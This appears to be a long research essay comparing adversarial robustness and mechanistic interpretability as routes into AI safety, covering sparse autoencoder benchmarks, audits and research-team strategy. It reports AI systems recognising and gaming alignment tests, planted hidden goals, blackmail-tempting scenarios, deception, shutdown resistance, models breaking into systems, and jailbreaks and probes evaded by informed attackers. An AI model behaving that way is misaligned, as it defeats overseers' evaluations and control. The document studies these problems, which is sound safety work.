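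A perfect score now looks impossible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that ranks first and used smaller ones to predict how robust accuracy would rise with more computing power. They expect it to level off near 90%. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on the attacked photographs, because some no longer looked like what their labels said. Matching people with existing methods would take 25,000 processors about 3,000 years.

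### Where robustness research stands now

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field's move to language models has made its problems worse. Researchers could define a successful attack on an image classifier exactly, because it had to change a photograph by no more than a set limit, ε, and make the classifier mislabel the result. They have no comparable definition for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards, because attackers may write anything and researchers disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated attacks could find the worst case for an image classifier, but people were still better at finding the worst prompts for a chatbot.

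Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it is useless, as a successful attack. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does will score well without being safer.

Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the field has moved from a toy problem to real security problems. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even if nobody can measure it precisely. They recommend narrower, exactly defined problems for scientific progress, because researchers who cannot solve those are unlikely to solve the vaguer ones.

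Some proposed interpretability safeguards monitor a model's internal activity for directions that signal bad behaviour. Adversarial robustness researchers once detected adversarial photographs in a similar way, until attackers learned to fool both the detector and the classifier. A probe that catches sabotage in a laboratory could fail in the same way against someone who knows the probe is there.

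### Interpretability without a scoreboard

Interpretability researchers mostly explored the insides of networks, published what they found and relied on one another's judgement of which findings were important. An experiment could disprove a claim about a circuit, but nobody could calculate that one account of the circuit was 3% better than another.

Common benchmarks for interpretability arrived only around 2025, about five years after *Zoom In*. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on several measures, and MIB tests how well different methods find the parts of a network that carry out a task. Robustness research got its standard test, AutoAttack, about seven years after the 2013 paper that revealed adversarial images, so interpretability was not unusually slow. But robustness papers had reported scores all along, even if those scores were often wrong.

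Critics of the exploratory style argue that weak results last longer when there is no benchmark to measure them against. A poor image classifier ranks low as soon as somebody tests it, but researchers can accept a mistaken explanation for years if it sounds plausible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) offers good evidence for this worry. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to reflect the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

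Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, a well-known language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations still predicted fairly well whether a review was positive, because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. A researcher who tested only a trained model might have claimed that it understood sentiment. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for sparse autoencoders and for methods that search for circuits.

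The simplest proposed remedy is to rerun every analysis on the same network with random weights and see how much of the finding remains, a test its proponents call a very low bar. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Comparing that network with a random one won't show which explanation is right.

Defenders of exploration reply that nobody can rank understanding on a leaderboard. A benchmark needs known correct answers, and there are none for a network trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can force a small network to use an algorithm they already know and test whether an interpretability method finds it, but that network may be unlike anything ordinary training produces.

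A single ranking would also make sense only if everyone wanted the same kind of explanation. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations with different goals, and propose judging claims on five dimensions instead of by one number. A leaderboard from 2020 would have ranked answers to the questions people were asking then, and it probably couldn't have rewarded the discovery of induction heads.

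The reply is convincing about discovery, but discoveries still need to be checked. The failed defences of 2018 suggest that the most valuable part of robustness culture was that outsiders could download a defence, attack it, and earn a publication if they broke it, rather than the scores. Interpretability could likewise reward people for breaking explanations, without ranking anyone. The exercise in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others search for it already comes close to this.

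### Entrants and their later careers

| | Adversarial robustness, about 2014–2020 | Mechanistic interpretability, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a first project | Usually one graphics processor, because the photographs are tiny | A laptop for the smallest language models |
| How beginners judge success | By a score | By experiments and the opinion of experienced researchers |
| Entrants' earlier fields | Mostly machine learning and computer security | Physics, mathematics and neuroscience as well as machine learning |
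| Stated motive | Mostly security, or understanding why models fail | Often the risks of advanced AI, especially among early entrants |
| Later work on alignment | Some leading figures, often after several years | Many fellowship alumni, but most entered recently |

In adversarial robustness, a first project took much less computation than building a top-ranked model. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images, which would take a single processor at least four weeks at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume.

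Adversarial robustness and interpretability research differed in motive. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini, Madry and seven co-authors wrote that one reason to study defences was that somebody might attack the system. Another was that machines were still far easier to fool than people, so robustness measured progress that ordinary accuracy missed. A researcher could accept both reasons and have no interest in alignment.

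The funders also had mixed motives. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme in 2019 to protect machine learning from deception. Open Philanthropy also paid for robustness research, including Madry's, as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. Robustness researchers could therefore accept safety money without changing what they studied, as could the professors who later took interpretability grants.

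Four of the best-known robustness researchers later took posts connected with advanced AI:

| Researcher | Robustness work | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Breaking other people's defences | Joined Anthropic in 2025, after several years at Google |
| Aleksander Madry | Adversarial training | Led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks from 2023, then moved to research on reasoning in 2024 |
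| Zico Kolter | Defences with mathematical guarantees | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee |
| Dan Hendrycks | Training methods and tests for image classifiers | Co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 |

Hendrycks has credited 80,000 Hours with turning him towards AI safety, so he seems to have taken up robustness to work on a problem he had already chosen. He would probably have entered alignment research without it. The same is likely true of Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked on provable defences and has since studied attention heads.

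Carlini, Madry and Kolter are better candidates. Carlini came from computer security and Madry from the theory of algorithms, and both built their reputations on problems that mattered regardless of one's views on AI catastrophe. Without robustness research, they might have had no skills that a safety team wanted. Madry's case also shows how easily people can leave safety work. Within about a year, OpenAI had moved him from assessing dangerous abilities to research on reasoning, which tends to make models more capable.

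The careers of four famous researchers are weak evidence about everyone else's, because those four are well known partly for the posts they took. Many less prominent researchers may have stayed with image classifiers or gone into ordinary industry jobs. The leaderboard would be a fairer starting point, because it links 98 defences to published papers, and someone could look up what each author did next.

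### Why the two routes are hard to compare

Robustness researchers had far fewer safety jobs to move to. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and MATS ran its first full-scale programme in 2022. A student who finished a doctorate on adversarial examples in 2018 and became worried about AI would have found only a handful of employers. If fewer robustness researchers than interpretability researchers moved into alignment, the lack of jobs could explain much of the difference.

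Language models then made attacks on AI a practical problem for every large developer. Companies wanted people who could break a chatbot's safeguards before the public did, and robustness researchers already had the right habits. Kolter helped develop an automated jailbreak method in 2023 and joined OpenAI's board the next year. He and Carlini might never have moved if ChatGPT had not appeared, so their careers are not clean evidence that robustness research leads people into alignment. ChatGPT also unsettled several of the physicists and neuroscientists who came to interpretability, so the same doubt applies to them.

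Interpretability also had an existing safety community. Newcomers often learned the subject from people who talked about catastrophic risk, on forums or in fellowships that selected for concern about it. Robustness students mostly learned their subject in university groups and at general machine-learning conferences. Even if interpretability newcomers are more likely to stay in safety, this may be because of the people they learned from rather than the subject itself.

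Comparing people who finished doctorates in robustness and in interpretability in the same recent year would remove much of this problem, because they would face the same job market, funders and chatbots. Any remaining difference could still come from who chose each subject, but that uncertainty would be much smaller.

The careers also suggest that moving into alignment can take years. Madry joined OpenAI's safety effort five years after his group's paper on adversarial training appeared at a conference, and Carlini reached Anthropic seven years after the paper that broke the ICLR defences. A count in 2020 would have missed both. Most people who entered through interpretability arrived after 2022, so a count today of the academics among them who have moved into alignment could be too low for the same reason.

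## Experiments on whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones

Researchers can test an interpretability method by giving it a practical task and checking whether a simpler method does as well. This is the closest equivalent to testing a defence in adversarial robustness by attacking it. In 2025 several teams ran such comparisons, mostly on sparse autoencoders. The results bear on how useful the recruits' work is, because someone who spends years on a tool that does no better than a well-written prompt might have done more good elsewhere in AI safety.

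Some of the simpler methods, such as prompting, are black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. Linear probes are also simple, but they read the model's internal activity. A probe that beats an autoencoder is therefore evidence against autoencoders but not against looking inside models. Sam Marks, who helped run the 2025 auditing exercise, is stricter and counts a probe as interpretability only when researchers use the direction it finds, not just its yes-or-no answers.

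### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder starts with x, the list of activations at one layer of a model. It converts x into a list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Wx + b).

Each row of W holds the weights for one feature, and b holds an adjustable offset for each. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = Df + c,

where each column of D is a feature's direction and c is another offset. As before, training minimises the squared error in the rebuilt activations plus λ times a penalty on f.

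The earlier example of a bridge in fog shows how this works. The bridge direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the fog direction (1, 0). Add a sunshine direction, (−1, 0), so that three features share two neurons. Suppose the offsets are zero and training has arrived at these weights:

- bridge = ReLU(1.25x₁₂), where x₁₂ is the second neuron's activation
- fog = ReLU(x₁₁ − 0.75x₁₂), where x₁₁ is the first neuron's activation
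- sunshine = ReLU(−x₁₁ + 0.75x₁₂)

For a bridge in fog, the activations are (2.2, 1.6) and the three strengths are 2, 1 and 0. For a bridge in sunshine, the activations are (0.2, 1.6) and the strengths are 2, 0 and 1. Both sets of strengths rebuild the activations exactly, although there are more features than neurons.

The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. It can depend on the features' total strength, which is 3 in both cases, or on the number of active features, which is 2. Penalizing total strength has the side effect of training the autoencoder to understate every feature. For example, if λ is 0.2, lowering the bridge feature from 2 to 1.9 raises the error by only 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Penalizing the number of active features avoids this. Another design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

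Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 features for a model that has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Each took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre processor, which a university group can afford. Researchers usually label the features by showing a language model the texts that activate each one most and asking it for a description.

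Dictionaries appealed to researchers because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. A linear probe for deception needs examples of deception, whereas a dictionary might include a dangerous concept that nobody had thought of. According to Marks, many people hoped for a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, which reviewers could then search for anything alarming. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the model's activations from a few features at a time, so the features may not be concepts the model uses.

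### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, published a test on a task that safety teams care about. They tried to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

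They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

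An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

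The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.04 to 0.05. The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had also missed the concept of harmful intent, or whether no small set of concepts could capture it.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it. This also helped the linear probe, so the final scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution.

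Marks objects that even with a perfect dictionary, probes that use only a few features might not work better on unfamiliar data. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate the dictionary is. He is probably right, but a safety team that wants to catch harmful requests still has no reason to prefer the autoencoder.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so their results are less likely to reflect an unlucky choice of task. One task was to tell whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. They imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

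With plenty of clean data, the autoencoder probe scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it among the probes to choose from slightly lowered the average score on new data. This can happen when a probe scores highest in validation by luck. To use invented numbers, a researcher might choose the autoencoder probe because it scores 0.91 against 0.90 in validation, then find that it scores 0.87 against 0.89 on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried giving the probes very few examples, making one answer rare, mislabelling some examples and changing the kind of text. Autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

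They also found that simpler tools could detect flaws in a dataset. A researcher can look up which texts most strongly activate an ordinary probe and notice what they have in common. In their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they still allow that some future kind of autoencoder might be useful. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the paper, so both negative results came partly from some of the method's most experienced users.

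### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added prompting as a harder comparison. It tested Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on 500 concepts per layer studied. A method had to recognise texts that contained a concept in the detection task, and make the model work the concept into its answers in the steering task.

A language model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A fluent answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question gets 0 overall because it scores 0 for following the instruction.

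| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
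| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not tested |

Taking the difference between average activations, as in the beginner's exercise on cheerful writing, beat autoencoders at both detection and steering. Bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the score rose to 0.917, though counting words did about as well. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

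The steering result counts against more interpretability methods than autoencoders, since prompting requires no access to a model's internals. However, a jailbreak can override a prompt. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would also have made autoencoders look much better at steering. They took labels from the tags people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others. With labels from several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with autoencoder features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

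This only partly restores the case for feature steering. For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and labels, after a check that favoured features with a strong effect on the model's output. They therefore tested good features, and used different concepts from those behind the LoRA score. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

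### Readable features from random networks

A feature's description can look right even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature.

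In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The likely reason is the same as for the probes on a random BERT: an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature even in an untrained network. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

Most features in random networks responded to only one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Autoencoders therefore seem to pick up something a model has learned, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

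Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders could recover them. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is worrying for safety because the concepts that matter most, such as a plan to deceive, may be rare.

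They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's output. One version was less random than it sounds, because each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. Even so, the usual scores evidently can't show that an autoencoder's dictionary of features is good.

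### The search for a hidden goal

The 2025 auditing exercise that Amodei described tested whether teams could find a planted flaw in a model without knowing in advance what it was, the task autoencoders were supposed to be best at. The flaw was a hidden goal, and some of the teams that found it had used interpretability tools.

They may not have needed those tools. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. A team could use it to search the model's training data for suspicious material without looking at the model's activations. Marks concluded from results like this that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought.

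Semantic search requires access to the training data, which outside inspectors often don't have. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a company can do without interpretability in cases like this one than that an outside auditor can. A model might also acquire a goal from the way its developers reward it, without any document that describes the goal, and searching the training data might not reveal it.

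*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that uncovered a hidden goal in a challenge earlier given to human teams. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. The agent could also chat with the model and analyse data, so its success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. But the example suggests that it is sensible to use internal evidence to form a hypothesis and ordinary testing to check it.

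### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best practical result so far comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. That could have meant that the model was safe, or that it behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features at different points in training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. These features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

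The researchers then subtracted such directions from the model's activations while it worked. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they took some directions from autoencoder features and others from contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario was real or fictional. The model said less often that it was being tested, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on both scenarios built to tempt the model and longer simulated conversations.

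A tester without access to the model's activations could also have become suspicious, because the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. That tester could then have written more realistic scenarios. But only a tester with access could keep the scenario exactly the same and weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. Doing this gave the researchers direct evidence that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

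The 8% doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering also disturbs a model in other ways, and both Hua and Transformer report that misbehaviour increased only in some cases. The result also depended on methods other than autoencoders. Contrasting prompts doesn't require an autoencoder, and subtracting the resulting direction is the cheerfulness exercise in reverse. The autoencoder's particular contribution was probably to show which concepts had grown during training, which is again a use for discovery.

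The problem persisted in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. A company can find the mentions by reading the model's answers, but it has to examine the model's internals to find the distinction in its representations.

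### Newer tools and stricter standards

The Jacobian lens has had less testing against simple alternatives. In what Anthropic presented as an early result, Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens. These comparisons between lenses don't show how much a lens adds to reading the model's written reasoning, which was enough for Nanda's team to explain why a model resisted being shut down. A lens should be most useful where the model leaves a step unwritten, as in the Dallas example.

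Other methods describe activations in ordinary sentences, and Barez and colleagues survey several in their November 2026 review. Researchers can copy an activation into a new prompt that asks the model to explain it, or train a language model to answer questions about activations. These methods appeal to newcomers because the answers are easy to read, but people can easily believe the answers even when they are wrong. Méloux and colleagues point out that language models can give confident and plausible reasons for predictions that had quite different causes.

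If such a method describes the activity behind the question about Dallas and mentions Texas, the describing model may have read this from the activations or guessed it from a trace of the word "Dallas". A fair test would give another model only the question and check whether its guesses are as good as the method's descriptions.

Results like those on random networks have helped raise standards of evidence. When Méloux and colleagues checked probes against a randomised network, some apparent discoveries disappeared and other effects became much smaller. Korznikov and colleagues propose using their partly random autoencoders as a routine check on new designs. Barez and colleagues describe a growing view that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should lead to better evaluations or other practical uses.

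### What a failed method can leave behind

None of these experiments can show whether the recruits wasted their time, because a method can fail and still have trained a good researcher. For example, small grants helped to pay for Hoagy Cunningham's early work on autoencoders, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also credits MATS with helping Cunningham. The next year, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Whether or not autoencoders prove useful, the project evidently helped to start a career at a company with a large safety team.

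The negative results are evidence of skill. Smith and colleagues tested autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a collection their own team had trained and released. The colleagues included Callum McDougall, who founded the ARENA course. The collection was public, so researchers at MIT, Stanford and the Technical University of Denmark could test it too, much as robustness researchers downloaded and attacked each other's defences.

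People who do this kind of work learn to choose a strong baseline, look for accidental clues in a dataset and test results on unfamiliar data, which are useful skills for almost any safety problem. Hua, for example, was a MATS fellow working on models trained to behave differently when tested, a problem Anthropic also encountered in Sonnet 4.5. But people who train in evaluations learn most of the same skills, perhaps sooner.

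## Whether newcomers kept coming after the doubts about sparse autoencoders

Two of the best-known interpretability teams changed direction as doubts about sparse autoencoders grew, which makes 2024 to 2026 a rough before-and-after test of the recruitment route. If newcomers had come mainly for autoencoders, or in the hope of understanding a network completely, fewer should have come once those teams turned away from both.

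| Date | Team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind | Gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority |
| 1 December 2025 | The same team | Gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic's interpretability team | Reported that over the past year it had shifted towards present-day safety work |

Anthropic's announcement is too recent to have affected any figures on newcomers, although its fellows may have noticed the shift earlier.

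### Why Nanda's team changed course

In March 2025 Nanda's team still thought sparse autoencoders were good for finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

The December change went much further. The team had been pursuing ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network more or less completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* instead proposed using whatever partial understanding helps with a specific safety problem, and measuring progress on a test task. The team calls this pragmatic interpretability.

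One reason was that models now deceive people, exploit loopholes and recognise tests, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. The team was also disappointed with attempts at complete understanding, including its own. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the smaller ones' errors weren't just noise. And when a researcher switches off one component of a network, others may take over its work, which hides what the component did.

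The team's main example was the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, where the most effective direction for making the model less aware of being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In 2024 the team would have expected autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier.

### What the team told other researchers to do

The team asked interpretability researchers who share its goals to start by choosing a test task. For example, someone who wants to catch scheming models might try to detect when current models lie about having faked software tests. The task has to be a good stand-in for the real problem. A detector that only flags a model for writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that hides its intentions.

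Researchers should then start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. People who prefer to explore should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once before moving on.

One MATS project that the team supervised shows how this can work. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, using a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ at each token:

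D = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)).

p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to the next token w. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 30% chance and the base model gives it 1%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, D is 0.3 × ln(30) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99), or about 0.78. If the two models give a token 90% and 88%, D is only about 0.002.

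The large differences were rare and mostly came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The base model could reconsider quite well once someone had written "Wait" for it, so perhaps it mainly failed to reconsider at the right times. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested this by generating text with the base model and using the reasoning model to determine when it should reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

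The team advises holding projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not carry over to modern systems, but beginners using the free teaching materials usually practise on them. On the other hand, simple methods need less computing power, which helps people outside the large companies.

The advice may also change who enters the field. A physicist attracted by the mathematics of circuits may not want to spend two weeks rewriting prompts. Google DeepMind says that working out why a real model deceived someone can also appeal to people who like scientific puzzles.

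If the change makes the work more useful but less attractive to outsiders, the route may be no better overall. In the invented case of 100 entrants, 60% of additional entrants stay in AI safety. If 40 are additional, 24 of them stay, and the other 60 entrants would have joined the field anyway. If these 84 people do work 0.7 times as useful as the alternative, the net result is (24 + 60) × 0.7 − 60 = −1.2 researchers. If usefulness rises to 0.85 but only 20 entrants are additional, 12 of them stay and the net result is (12 + 80) × 0.85 − 80 = −1.8 researchers, so the more useful work does not make up for the lost recruits.

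### Anthropic's different reasons

Anthropic's team also moved towards practical work, but for slightly different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Nanda's team had come to rely more on reading models' written reasoning because it worked surprisingly well. Lindsey worries that it will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, safety teams will need more people who can read a model's activations.

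They also need investigators. After Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic had to explain what the models were "thinking" and what had influenced their decisions. The team still does basic science on how models think and how their training generalises, so Anthropic still has work for people who come for the science.

Lindsey also favours more curiosity-driven research than Nanda's team recommends. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds test tasks useful as a final check but is wary of organising research around them. According to Google DeepMind, this approach suits Lindsey's group because it has early access to new models and excellent judgement about what to pursue, but most newcomers have neither.

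### The case for curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, responded to the December 2025 announcement by defending open-ended science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had the theories. Ngo thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years, roughly the time horizon of Nanda's team.

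Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety that seem reliably good. The other is agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Ngo fears the next generation will abandon fundamental understanding "before they even know what they've given up on".

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a theory of intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

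Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team expects too many to do so anyway, because researchers find basic science most appealing. That is a good reason to advise existing researchers to be more practical, but a weaker reason to offer newcomers only practical work, since the appeal of basic science may be what brings some of them in.

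One critic called pragmatic interpretability a trap, because working with activations is harder and more expensive than writing prompts, yet researchers who do it have to compete on the same task with people who only write prompts. If scores decide which projects continue, a project that taught people something about the model may lose to one that didn't. The proposal partly allows for this, because a test task can be a prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. But an idea that needs five years to produce a prediction would still be at a disadvantage.

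Some researchers never accepted that the ambitious aim was in trouble. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match a network's behaviour more rigorously.

### Cammarata's case that networks are legible

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay gave the ambitious side new hope. He now attributes most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and gradually comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects were unrelated.

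He gives a similar explanation for the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network short of neurons should represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. To check this, Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things. If language models work the same way, newcomers could study their neurons without first training an autoencoder. Cammarata calls the essay on these experiments a working hypothesis.

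The follow-up research is mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In one test, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

That test used a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Larger models may therefore be proportionally cleaner but still take much more work to understand.

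*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, supports part of Cammarata's argument. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

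Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons are in superposition. But she does expect something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is greater there. The residual stream would therefore not be easy to interpret just because the neurons were free of superposition.

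Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly, and Jacob Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand. Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch, though he does not oppose the field. He argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

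### Signs of changed appeal

The essay came too late to affect the 2026 figures, and total interest was still growing before it appeared. The 2026 workshop, the first after the announcement of pragmatic interpretability, received more than twice as many papers as the previous one. Applications to MATS rose by about 52% between summer 2025 and summer 2026. The number of people interested in interpretability is therefore very unlikely to have fallen.

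Interpretability may still have grown more slowly than AI safety as a whole. The 2026 workshop had 43% more papers than the full 2025 total, even with single-author papers and those by repeat first authors excluded from the 2026 count. MATS applications grew slightly more. But the two growth figures measure different things, and the 2026 paper count is deliberately low, so the comparison is inconclusive.

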